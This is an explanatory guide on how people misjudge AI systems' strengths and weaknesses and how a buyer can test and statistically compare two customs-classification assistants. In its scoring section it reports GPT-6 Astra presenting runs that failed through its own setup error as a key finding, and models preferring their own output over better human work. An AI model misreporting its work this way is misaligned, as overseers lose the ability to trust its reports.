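In the "ability model" of how people judge one another, each person has a single level of ability within a field such as mathematics, and each task has a single level of difficulty. More able people do better on every task, and everyone does worse on harder ones. Success on a hard task is therefore strong evidence of high ability, and failure on an easy one strongly suggests low ability. For example, an applicant who can't work out 7 × 8 makes a worse impression than one who can't solve a difficult equation. School tests rely on similar assumptions, which work reasonably well for people.

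Projection comes in when people apply this model to AI with human difficulty ratings:

*perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI*

The number λ runs from 0, for someone who does not project at all, to 1, for someone who judges AI entirely by human difficulty.

Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice questions from TIMSS, an international school mathematics test, and measured each question's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. They then gave the questions to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, but a question's difficulty for people did not predict whether ChatGPT would answer it correctly. It missed roughly a fifth of both the easiest and the hardest questions.

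The 911 people who predicted ChatGPT's performance expected a quite different pattern, giving it about a 90% chance of answering correctly on the easiest questions and 65% on the hardest. Their average prediction of 80% was almost exactly right, so they had a good idea of how often ChatGPT would fail but little idea of which questions it would get wrong. A buyer who has read accurate test scores could be in the same position.

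People also learned from examples as the ability model predicts. After seeing ChatGPT succeed on a question, they raised their estimate for another question by an extra 1.6 points for every 10 points harder the first question was for humans. After a failure, they lowered their estimate by about 0.8 points less for the same added difficulty. In Zaino's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), Raux says people overreact both to successes on hard questions and to mistakes on easy ones. Vendors have a strong incentive to fill a demonstration with successes on hard tasks.

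Dreyfuss and Raux do not call projection a bias. Most users know very little about how a model works, so human performance is a natural place to start. Someone who ignored how hard tasks are for people and learned about each task separately would make fewer systematic errors but might learn much more slowly.

### All-or-nothing adoption

Someone who thinks of ability as a single level will expect a system that beats the staff at one task to beat them at others too. Dreyfuss and Raux tested how this belief affects decisions about adopting AI. They sorted mathematics questions into an easy set, which people answered correctly 78% of the time, and a hard set, which people answered correctly 23% of the time. The AI was right 66% of the time on both. Participants made 60 choices about whether to give a question to a person or to the AI, and learned after each one whether their pick had succeeded.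 They then chose who should answer ten more questions from each set.

The best decision was to split the work between people and the AI, which would get 14.4 of the final 20 questions right on average. Giving everything to the AI would get 13.2 right, and giving everything to people would get 10.1.

One group saw the AI presented as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other group saw a "black box", which the instructions described without human terms. In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI all the work and 55% split it correctly, compared with 15% and 73% in the black-box group. Presenting AI as human-like seems to encourage people to expect human patterns of strength and weakness.

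These figures come from only 59 and 58 people. An earlier, larger sample of 150 and 159 people also showed less full adoption with the black box, but no increase in correct decisions. Dreyfuss and Raux attribute the lack of increase to participants misjudging which set was harder, and for the smaller sample they labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school". The effect on full adoption is better supported than the improvement in decisions because it appeared in both samples.

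In their mathematical model, a firm that projects completely (λ = 1) and keeps learning from results never settles in the long run on using AI for only one of two kinds of task, even when that would be most profitable. If the AI does better than the staff on one kind, the firm infers that the AI has more ability and hands over the other kind too. If the AI does worse, the firm stops using it altogether. In a version where the technology improves over time, the firm adopts AI too late and then uses it for too many tasks.

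Real people are less extreme, since more than half of even the Morgan group found the right split. But the customs manager could easily make a milder version of the mistake. After seeing Assistant A classify a difficult chemical correctly, she might let it read the invoices too, without having seen it read any.

### Rejecting a good system

The same reasoning can lead a buyer to turn down a system that would have worked well for her. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to a collection of answers that people have checked, so its advice is sound, but it sometimes misinterprets the question and gives advice about something else.

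If someone asks Dewey which car seat to buy, it might explain where in the car to install one, or it might recommend a brand of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily have made the first mistake. The researchers searched real conversations for pairs of answers like these, where users had asked the same thing in different words. They had parents rate the answers and kept five pairs in which both answers were equally useless but one misunderstanding seemed more reasonable than the other.

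They then showed 905 current or expecting parents three useful answers followed by two useless ones. Half of the parents saw useless answers from the more reasonable side of the pairs, and the other half saw useless answers from the stranger side. Afterwards, each parent could choose a link to Dewey or to a collection of parenting articles. Dewey was chosen by 49% of parents who saw the reasonable errors and 39% of those who saw the strange ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used it, or only about 15 and 6 people.

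Dewey's users rate most of its answers as highly useful, so the parents who gave up on it probably lost a useful tool. A buyer who can't check answers might even have reason to prefer the strange errors, because anyone can see that baby food is the wrong subject, but that buyer can't see that a plausible tariff code is wrong.

A mistaken rejection is also hard to correct. In Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematical model, using no AI is always a stable outcome, because a firm that doesn't use the system never sees results that could change its mind. A firm that uses it too widely can learn from the resulting mistakes if someone notices them.

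People who keep using an AI system after it fails may come to mind the failure less. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), participants rated failures of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for users. They judged a failure less severe, and were more willing to delegate again, if they had already experienced it. Experience may give people a more realistic sense of how serious failures are, but people who find failures tolerable are also more likely to keep using agents and so experience more failures.

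### How uneven current models are

The experiments used older models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2, all from 2023 or earlier. But they mainly measured how people draw inferences. Whether those inferences still mislead people depends on how closely the tasks that are hard for current models match those that are hard for humans.

Recent evidence suggests that AI models still fail at some tasks people find easy. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The prompts come in groups of four close variants, and the same five models got all four right in an average of only 85.8% of groups. The best model did so in 92.4% of groups. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam'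 Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra.

Kelly and colleagues chose prompts on which a failure would be surprising, so the exam probably makes models look less reliable than they are on everyday easy tasks. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which matters to anyone whose work involves scanned documents.

*Artificial Effort* (2026) found much larger differences on simple tasks that economists use in experiments. Across 23 models, average accuracy was 100% on adding small numbers but 27.2% on counting zeros and 37% on a task called string entry, although economists had traditionally considered addition more demanding. These averages include older and weaker models, so the best current models would do better on counting and string entry.

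As models become more capable, how hard a task is for people may become a worse guide to how hard it is for a model. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) examined models on competition mathematics and found that, as their reasoning improved, they solved more of the problems people find hard, and the difficulty of a problem for the models became less related to its difficulty for people.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) treats this unevenness as an information problem. A system can be very good on average and still be hard to use well if its users can't tell where it is weak. The paper cites a field experiment with management consultants, in which AI substantially improved work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that strong results on standard tests may lead practitioners to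 expect the same gains on untested tasks.

Experience with AI may not be enough to correct these expectations. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked people to predict what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf in decisions with no single right answer, such as how much risk to take with money. On average, the predictions were much closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's, and each person's predictions leaned towards their own choices. People with more experience of generative AI did not predict any better.

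Customs work includes such decisions too. When two tariff codes are defensible, one company will choose the one with the lower duty and another will ask for a ruling. A cautious manager may assume that Assistant A is cautious as well.

### Watching a demonstration

**The buyer should choose the tasks.** Even an honest vendor will naturally show what the product does well. If the vendor already knows that the system will succeed on a task, then success was certain whether the system gets 60% or 95% of such tasks right, so by Bayes' rule it should not change the buyer's belief about that rate. The manager should bring shipments from her own files, with codes that the broker has confirmed. Unpublished codes are best, because a model may have seen published ones in training. Dreyfuss and Raux took a similar precaution by including many questions that were not available online.

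The demonstration should include tasks that look easy, such as copying container numbers from a scan, adding up the lines of an invoice or counting the packages on a list. The manager would not think of testing a job applicant on these, but a system that succeeds on the difficult chemical may still fail at them. She should choose tasks in proportion to the work she plans to hand over, so a system that will mostly read invoices should be tested mostly on invoices.

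**A buyer should repeat her questions.** A system that gets a question right 80% of the time will usually look perfect if it answers only once. The chance that it gets three independent tries right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so even three successes are weak evidence of reliability. She should also vary the details, because Llama-2's two football questions were nearly identical. A demonstration is too short for the scored trials needed to measure reliability properly, but a few repeats can expose a system that succeeds only some of the time.

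**Write down beforehand what each result would show.** This makes it harder to let one impressive answer settle everything, or one silly mistake. For the manager, the notes might look like this:

| Task | If the system succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Copy container numbers from scanned invoices | Try it on a larger batch of scans | Staff keep copying them, and classification stays under consideration |
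| Classify ordinary goods with confirmed codes | Try it on more goods of the same kind | Do not use it for classification |
| Classify goods that fall under an obscure exception | Conclude nothing about ordinary goods | Send exceptions to the broker |
| Choose between two defensible codes | Check that its reasons fit company policy | Staff make these choices |

Each row leads to a decision about one kind of work, so she can adopt the system for some tasks and not for others. A firm that projects completely never settles on partial adoption.

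She can also write down numbers, using a method from the experiment by Biswas and colleagues. Before each task they asked people how likely the assistant was to be right, and what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong one. The gap between the last two figures reveals how firmly someone holds their starting belief. Suppose the manager starts at 60% for ordinary goods, and would go up to 64% after a right answer and down to 54% after a wrong one. Dividing 1 by the gap of 0.10 and subtracting 1 gives 9, which means that she treats her starting belief as if it rested on nine earlier answers. Bayes' rule then gives

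*new belief = (starting belief × 9 + right answers) ÷ (9 + answers seen)*

If the system classifies eight out of ten products correctly, her belief should rise to (5.4 + 8) ÷ 19, or about 71%. The people in the experiment changed their beliefs only about half as much as the rule implied, which would leave her at about 65%. The calculation assumes that the ten products resemble the goods she will ship, and it applies only to ordinary goods. She would need a separate starting belief and count for container numbers.

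## Choosing who judges: managers, experienced users and the need for feedback

The manager could ask others to help her judge the assistants. Her director has run companies for twenty years, a colleague in IT follows AI closely, and the company's clerks could use Assistant A for a month and report back. None of them knows customs law well enough to check a tariff code, but she might expect people with senior rank, knowledge of AI or long experience using an assistant to be harder to mislead.

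### Senior staff

In August 2026 the workplace research company Charter surveyed 5,002 US office workers who use AI in their jobs, all at companies with at least 100 employees. Peck (2026) reports in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* that 32.8% of executives and 34.8% of managers said they trust AI more than their own judgment, compared with 16.3% of staff who manage nobody. Only 503 respondents were executives, so their figure has a margin of error of about 4 points even if the sample was random. The difference between executives and managers could be due to chance, but the gap between those two groups and other staff is much too large for that.

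Executives were also more than twice as likely as other workers to trust AI over a knowledgeable colleague, as Batchelder (2026) reports in *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much*. Among executives, 81% said they always or usually check the facts in AI output before using it, compared with 71% of workers. Yet executives were 3.3 times as likely as workers to use outputs they doubt. Both findings can be true, since a person can check an answer, remain unsure and use it anyway.

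These findings are all self-reported. People may say they check facts because they know they should, and Peck points out that the survey did not measure whether executives follow AI's advice in consequential decisions. Trusting a model over oneself also isn't always a mistake. If the director has a question about Brazilian tax law, a leading model probably knows more than he does. So the survey shows that senior people report more trust, but not that they accept more wrong answers.

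Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price. Each saw a recent price chart and privately forecast the price one month ahead, according to Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*. Some then discussed the question with peers, while others consulted ChatGPT. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their new forecasts were less accurate than their first ones. Those who talked to peers became more conservative, and their forecasts improved.

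Nearly 300 people is a fair number, but they all made forecasts about one stock over one month. If Nvidia's price had risen sharply, the optimistic forecasts might have been more accurate. The result is therefore better evidence that ChatGPT raised people's forecasts than that it generally makes forecasts worse.

Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest that managers deferred to ChatGPT's authoritative voice, that ChatGPT relied on past price trends and lacked a person's emotional caution, and that people in a group restrain one another. The two groups differed in all these ways, so the experiment can't show how much the voice contributed. A follow-up could give one group ChatGPT's forecast in its usual prose and another group the same forecast as a bare number. It would also need participants from lower ranks, because an experiment with only managers and executives can't show whether they are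 easier to sway than other people.

### People who know about AI

The colleague in IT may seem a safer judge than the director. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people who know more about AI are better at judging work they do with it. In the first study, 246 people answered 20 logical reasoning questions from the US Law School Admission Test, consulting ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least once per question as required. Afterwards they estimated how many questions they had got right.

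The second study, with 452 people, added a group that worked without AI and promised everyone a bonus for an accurate estimate.

| | Actual score (out of 20) | Estimated score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, with ChatGPT | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Second study, with ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Second study, without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

People who used ChatGPT overestimated their scores by nearly four points, but so did people who worked without it. In the second study, AI users scored 3.6 points higher than the other group and estimated their scores 3.5 points higher, so they had a good idea of how much AI helped. The first study had suggested that AI makes overconfidence worse, but its comparison group came from another team's earlier research. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, also found no significant difference between people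 with and without AI in how well they predicted their scores on a final test. On average, its participants slightly underestimated their scores.

For a buyer, people's estimates of ChatGPT matter more than their estimates of themselves. Working alone, ChatGPT averaged 13.65 out of 20 over 100 runs, but participants in the first study guessed afterwards that it would have scored 17.7 on average. Some impossible answers above 20 inflate that average, but subgroups with no sign of such answers also guessed about 18. During the session, participants raised their ranking of ChatGPT's logical reasoning from above 70% of AI systems to above 76%. They had worked through 20 questions with it without learning which answers were right.

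The same people filled in a questionnaire about their knowledge of AI. Those who rated their technical understanding higher did not score any better, but they overestimated their scores more, with a correlation of about 0.2 in both studies. In the second study, they were also somewhat worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

A correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people, so the colleague in IT isn't necessarily a bad judge. The questionnaire also recorded what people believed they knew, and someone who overrates their knowledge of AI may overrate their test score for the same reason, a weakness Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge. Live Science's *The more that people use AI* presents the result as an effect of using AI more, but the study measured self-rated knowledge. Still, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI had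 no advantage, which makes sense because someone can know how a language model works without knowing whether a particular answer is right.

Most participants did little to check ChatGPT's answers. About 59% described relying heavily on it, for example by pasting in the question and accepting the reply. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that most participants rarely prompted it more than once per question. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) suggests that people don't check because a quick, fluent answer removes the feeling of difficulty that normally leads them to do so.

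Just receiving advice can also raise confidence. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025), 300 people planned events, and the researchers randomly chose who would see an AI's suggestions. Those who saw them became more confident in the AI and in themselves. In an earlier study by the same team, the researchers removed a key step from the suggestions and let 200 people choose whether to see them. People who took the advice wrote more detailed plans but tended to miss the step the AI had left out.

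### Experience with and without feedback

The clerks would have a month with Assistant A, much longer than anyone had in these experiments. Whether the extra time helps depends on what they can learn from it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that measured how people's reliance on an assistant changes as they see more of its advice.

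Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. The researchers had picked questions that people find hard, each with two possible answers. One question was whether a billiard ball or a model of the Earth shrunk to the same size would be smoother. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for.

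In the first four conversations, a "helpful" assistant always argued for the right answer, a "mixed" one did so twice and an "unhelpful" one never did. In the fifth, the assistant disagreed with every participant's original answer. The table shows how often participants then adopted the assistant's answer. Participants given feedback learned the correct answer after each conversation.

| Experiment | Feedback | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
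|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: question people were least sure of | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: question people were least sure of | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: question people were sure of and had right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: question people were sure of and had right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: question people were sure of, AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: question people were sure of, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

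The first two experiments had 123 and 128 students and differed only in whether the students received feedback. With feedback, people followed the unhelpful assistant much less often than the helpful one, although 61% still followed it, well above the roughly 40% who would have switched by chance. Without feedback, there was no detectable difference between how readily people accepted the fifth piece of advice after four wrong answers and after four right ones.

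Because the researchers ran those experiments at different times, the two groups of students might have differed in other ways. The third experiment dealt with this by randomly choosing which of its 420 students received feedback. It was also a harder test for the assistant, which had to talk people out of a right answer they were very sure of. Without feedback, the consistently wrong assistant still succeeded 48% of the time. The helpful assistant's rate was 38%, but the difference was not significant, so the figures don't show that bad advice was more persuasive.

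Some of the students in the third experiment saw only a one-line hint that gave the supposedly correct answer. Hints changed fewer minds than conversations did, 17% compared with 42% overall. But people again distinguished good hints from bad ones only when they had feedback. They followed 25% of hints from the helpful source and 6% from the unhelpful one when they had feedback, compared with 19% and 16% when they didn't. Feedback therefore seems to work by teaching people how often a source is right, whether or not the source explains its answers.

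Feedback also had a drawback. In the third experiment, the assistant always argued for a wrong answer at the end. When feedback had shown people that their assistant was helpful, 67% followed it to the wrong answer, compared with 38% without feedback. Feedback can show a buyer that a system is usually right, which she needs to know before choosing one, but staff who have learned to trust a good system may be more likely to accept its occasional mistakes.

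The fourth experiment recruited adults online and gave some of them a human adviser, another participant with the same instructions to persuade. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, 83% of people with an AI adviser adopted its answer, compared with 50% of people with a human adviser. The AI's messages were about four times as long, which may have made them more persuasive, since longer explanations also raised confidence in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. Trust in the AI had little room to grow, and a record of helpful advice did not significantly raise it above its level in the first conversation. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in AI advice and lose it when they see evidence of mistakes.

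A buyer might consider a weak product somewhat like the mixed assistant, which was right half the time, but she is unlikely to meet one that is always wrong. In the second experiment, where people got no feedback, they followed the mixed assistant about as often as the helpful one. When people got feedback in the fourth experiment, they followed the mixed assistant much less often than the helpful one. If the manager's clerks never learn which tariff codes were right, they may not notice the difference between an excellent assistant and one that gets half their questions wrong.

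People rejected some bad advice even without feedback. When the assistant disagreed with them during the first four conversations of the third experiment, they adopted 81% of its true answers and 48% of its false ones. Yet they did not become more wary of the unhelpful assistant afterwards. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to decide that the assistant was unreliable.

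Earlier studies with human advisers found that people can sometimes recognise a poor source without feedback. In one, advisers estimated the dates of historical events, and an estimate can be absurd enough to reveal ignorance. Anyone who knows roughly when the United States became independent would distrust an adviser who dated its constitution to 1450. A poor adviser is much harder to recognise when both possible answers are plausible and the adviser argues fluently for the wrong one. Someone who doesn't know the tariff is closer to this situation when judging advice on tariff codes.

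Participants who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability answered more of the original questions correctly, but they were no harder for the assistant to persuade. Only 3% of the expertise ratings were "advanced", however, so this finding is weak evidence about professionals such as customs brokers. Participants who enjoy thinking hard about problems were somewhat harder to persuade.

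The experiments may overstate how easily staff would accept an assistant's false answers. Participants earned no money for right answers, most conversations lasted only a minute or so, and the assistants were designed to argue for false answers. A clerk who has to sign a customs declaration would probably take more care. But the main comparison held in both student samples. In Sah and colleagues' weight-guessing game, an adviser's accuracy likewise mattered only with feedback.

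### Why executives might report more trust

Feedback may also help explain the Charter survey. Brian Elliott, who co-wrote Charter's report, told Batchelder that AI is good at the summaries and high-level answers leaders need, while workers deal with specifics, where its gaps show. If so, executives may trust AI more because it does their kind of work better, but they may also be less likely to discover its mistakes. A director who reads a summary of a forty-page contract may never learn what it left out, whereas a clerk who submits a wrong container number soon hears from the port.

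Researchers can't separate these possibilities with the survey, but they could give executives and clerks the same summaries, some with known omissions, and compare how many each group accepts. Meanwhile, the manager can infer very little from the director's good experience with summaries about how well the AI handles tariff codes.

Elliott thinks pressure may be the biggest cause, because many leaders have to move fast and are expected to have all the answers. That would explain why they use outputs they doubt. This explanation fits less well with their claim to check facts more often than other staff, unless they overstate their checking. The survey also found that a third of executives say they trust a machine's judgment over their own. This conflicts with Elliott's other claim, that AI suits executives who are "seldom wrong, never in doubt", because such people should trust their own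 judgment more.

His remaining explanation is that executives are less afraid of losing their jobs over a mistake. This could explain much of the gap in using doubtful outputs, but fear of punishment affects what people do with an answer more than whether they believe it. His explanation also doesn't show why managers, who presumably have more to fear than executives, reported just as much trust.

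Part of the gap could come from workers' reluctance to tell a survey that AI's judgment is better than theirs. In separate interviews with 91 workers, Charter's researchers found that people who get better at using AI also see more clearly how much work it can do without them, which could explain that reluctance. Batchelder reports that 85% of executives were at least somewhat optimistic about AI's effect on their organisation, compared with 56% of employees, so ordinary staff may be expressing a general unease about AI as well as a view of its accuracy.

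None of these explanations has been tested, and several could be true at once. The manager should consider the one about the consequences of errors even if it explains little of the trust. The director may approve Assistant A and never deal with a rejected declaration, because the consequences would fall on clerks, brokers and customers. Before he decides, the manager should find out who would have to correct a wrong code and who would pay the penalty.

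### What users' opinions of a pilot can show

Many companies run a pilot in which some staff use a system for a few weeks and then say what they think of it. Jones and colleagues asked their participants similar questions at the end. The table shows how often people thought the assistant had said something incorrect, on a scale from 1 to 7, and how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation.

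| | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect statements, with feedback | 3.0 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Incorrect statements, without feedback | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Would follow its advice, with feedback | 4.1 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| Would follow its advice, without feedback | 4.5 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

Without feedback, people gave the same ratings to an assistant that had been right half the time and one that had been wrong every time in the first four conversations. They noticed that the helpful assistant made fewer mistakes, so their opinions had some value, but they were not significantly more willing to rely on it. In the third experiment, even their estimates of its mistakes reflected its record only when they had feedback.

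Ratings were also a poor guide to behaviour. People with feedback rated the unhelpful assistant only 2.5 for reliability, yet 61% of them still adopted its last answer. The manager therefore can't assume that clerks who call themselves sceptical will catch errors, before or after the purchase.

If clerks can't tell whether the codes are right, surveying four hundred of them instead of forty would only measure their shared impression more precisely. Rising satisfaction during the pilot would also be weak evidence, because the people in Fernandes and colleagues' first study thought more highly of ChatGPT after using it, even though they hadn't learned their results.

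The clerks' opinions would still be valuable on whether Assistant A is easy to use, saves time and can read the company's invoices at all. The clerks can also judge its accuracy on tasks where mistakes show up quickly, such as copying container numbers or adding up an invoice. A wrong tariff code may go unnoticed until an audit, so a month without complaints about the codes would give the manager almost no evidence that they were right. To judge the codes, the clerks need someone to give them the correct answers during the trial.

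The customs broker can supply those answers, so the broker is a better judge of the codes than the director, the colleague in IT or any number of clerks. Because even people who considered themselves knowledgeable were swayed by a fluent argument, the broker should write down a code for each shipment before seeing the assistant's. The director can then decide what error rate the company can accept, since his experience is relevant to that decision.

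## Testing a system before buying it

With a broker to supply the correct codes, the manager can give both assistants the same real shipments and count how many each gets right. The result depends on choices such as whether a partial answer counts and how many mistakes are too many. She should write down her choices before she sees any answers, because afterwards she will know which choice favours the assistant she likes.

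### Defining the task and its errors

A buyer can score an assistant on "Give the full tariff code for this shipment, using its invoice and product description" because it has a right answer, while "help with customs" is too vague to score. The buyer has to specify the full code because most countries share the first six digits and add their own after them, so an assistant that gets only the first six right may still apply the wrong duty.

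Wrong codes don't all cost the same. A code with too low a duty can lead to back payments and a penalty, while one with too high a duty makes the company overpay, which it may never notice. If the assistant abstains, by declining to answer or saying it does not know, the company pays a broker's fee. Assistant B tends to offer two codes and recommend a ruling. She should treat this as an abstention, because counting it as right whenever either code matches would give B two guesses.

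The buyer needs a separate column for abstentions. If she counts them as wrong, guessing never lowers an assistant's score. If she leaves them out of the total, an assistant could score 100% by answering only the five easiest questions.

Then she sets the pass mark, say at most 20 wrong codes in 200 shipments. A sensible mark depends on how accurate her clerks already are, so she should have the broker check the codes they gave the same shipments. A 10% error rate is an improvement if the clerks get 15% wrong, but not if they get 3% wrong. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* also uses a human standard, for freelance projects such as architecture and graphic design. Evaluators judge whether each AI deliverable is at least as good as one a paid professional produced. The best model in that comparison, Claude Fable 5, met the standard on 15.8% of projects.

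### Drawing the cases and fixing the answers

The 200 shipments should be a random draw from the past year's files. If she picks them by hand, she will probably remember the strange ones and forget the hundreds of routine ones that make up most of the work.

A random draw may contain too few of the goods that worry her most. If chemicals make up 5% of shipments, 200 cases will include only about ten. She can draw 50 chemicals and 150 other goods instead, and restore the true proportions afterwards:

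*overall accuracy = sum over kinds of goods of (share of the company's shipments × accuracy on that kind)*

On a test of 50 chemicals and 150 other goods, an assistant that gets 70% of the chemicals and 90% of the other goods right scores 170 out of 200, or 85%. Chemicals make up 5% of the company's actual mix of goods, so the assistant's accuracy on that mix is 0.05 × 70% + 0.95 × 90%, or 89%.

The broker then writes down a code for every shipment before either assistant answers. Experts can make mistakes when writing answers, even for well-known tests. Humanity's Last Exam is a public set of very hard questions for AI models. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that a close review of 99 of its physics questions found 16 whose official answers were incorrect or physically impossible. On those questions, a flawless physicist would lose marks to a model that made the same mistakes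 as the answer key.

A second broker could independently code 40 of the shipments, and the two brokers could settle any differences before the trial. Some errors in the key will still be found only when an assistant gives a better code than the broker did. The broker should re-examine every case where either assistant disagrees with the key, without knowing the source of each code. Rechecking only the cases marked against the manager's preferred assistant would bias the result in its favour.

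### Running and scoring the trial

A colleague runs the shipments through both assistants and copies the codes into a plain spreadsheet under random labels. Comparing codes takes no judgment, so Assistant A's clear paragraphs can't raise its score. The clerks can rate the full answers for readability, since they will have to work with them, but those ratings should not count toward the score for correctness.

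Systems that write letters or reports are harder to score, because the expert needs a list of what a good answer must contain. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI graded models on its own work against the standards it applies to its employees. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with too small a limit on the length of the models' output, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models. A report can meet most of the requirements and still be useless because of one such error, so the expert should mark some requirements as essential and fail any answer that misses one.

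Using another AI model to grade the answers can introduce bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models, which score answers in place of people, on school mathematics problems. One of them, AllenAI-Llama-8B, picked the right answer over a wrong one 81% of the time when the right answer was concise and 56% when it was verbose. Another, DeBERTa, showed the opposite pattern, picking the right answer 50% of the time when it was concise and 84% when it was verbose. In a later round of Epoch's project, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that models chose their own output over better human work. An automatic grader may still save time on a large trial, but the expert should first grade a sample by hand and check whether the grader agrees.

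Each assistant should get every shipment three times, in a fresh conversation each time, with the product description reworded at least once. Individual answers may change between runs even when the total score barely does, because new mistakes can replace old ones. In *CIVI* (2026), a test of questions about civic information, models answered the same 410 questions three times, and a model's best and worst runs differed by only 2.2 points on average, which could still hide many changed answers.

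Kelly and colleagues measured this variation in Humanity's First Exam. The five best models scored roughly ten points lower on average when they had to succeed consistently, and smaller models fared much worse. In a comparison of 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, every model could solve at least 98.5% of the prompt groups given four attempts, but the weakest solved only 18.6% consistently. The manager should therefore find out which model a product runs on and test that one.

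For each assistant, she should report its accuracy on the first try and the share of shipments it got right all three times. Testing 200 shipments three times each does not give her 600 independent cases, because a shipment that is hard the first time will usually be hard again.

### Two assistants and 200 shipments

Suppose these are the first-try results:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
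| Assistant A (polished) | 164 | 36 | 0 |
| Assistant B (plainer) | 174 | 18 | 8 |

A gets 82% right and B gets 87%. Another 200 shipments would have given somewhat different figures, so the manager needs to know how far a gap of 5 points could be luck. The usual formula treats the two scores as independent, as if each assistant had received its own set of shipments:

*margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18 ÷ 200 + 0.87 × 0.13 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.07*

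The gap is then 5 points, plus or minus 7, so B could be anywhere from 2 points worse to 12 points better. A careful manager might conclude that the trial had not shown which system was better.

But both assistants had the same shipments, and this formula throws that information away. Much of the uncertainty comes from whether the draw happened to contain easy or hard goods, which affects both assistants alike. Matching the answers case by case removes most of it:

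| | B right | B wrong or abstained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 159 | 5 | 164 |
| A wrong | 15 | 21 | 36 |
| Total | 174 | 26 | 200 |

Both assistants succeeded on 159 shipments and neither did on 21, so those 180 can't show which one is better. Of the other 20, B alone was right on 15 and A alone on 5. If the assistants were equally good, each of these 20 cases would be like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5, in either direction, is

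*p = 2 × (chance of 15 or more heads in 20 tosses) = 2 × 21,700 ÷ 1,048,576 ≈ 0.04*

Statisticians call this comparison McNemar's test. The paired margin of error is about 4.3 points instead of 7, which puts B's lead between 1 and 9 points. The evidence for B is fairly good, though far from overwhelming. It would be weaker if she had tried six assistants and reported only the most striking pair. It would also be weaker if she had looked at the results every 20 shipments and stopped as soon as B was far enough ahead, which is another reason to fix the number of cases beforehand.

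B could beat A and still not be good enough, so the pass mark is a separate question. A fails the mark of 20 wrong codes, and B passes with 18. However, 18 errors in 200 are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 6% to 14%. If the manager needed to be confident that the rate was below 10%, she should have allowed at most 12 wrong codes. Both systems would have failed this stricter test, which a system with a true error rate of 10% would pass only about 3% of the time.

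### Pricing the errors

So far every wrong code has counted the same. With invented but plausible costs, the comparison looks like this:

| | Cost of each | A's number | A's cost | B's number | B's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code with too low a duty | $900 | 12 | $10,800 | 10 | $9,000 |
| Code with too high a duty | $150 | 24 | $3,600 | 8 | $1,200 |
| Abstention | $40 | 0 | $0 | 8 | $320 |
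| Total | | | $14,400 | | $10,520 |

B saves $3,880 over 200 shipments, or $19.40 per shipment. A company with 5,000 shipments a year could pay up to $97,000 more a year for B before A became the better buy. The abstentions hardly matter, because each one would have to cost $525 to cancel B's advantage.

The saving is less certain than B's lead in accuracy. B made half as many errors as A, but it made 10 expensive ones to A's 12, a difference that could easily be chance. If 14 of B's 18 errors had been expensive, its total would have been $13,520 and its advantage only $4.40 per shipment. When one kind of error accounts for most of the cost, it makes sense to test extra cases of the goods where that error occurs.

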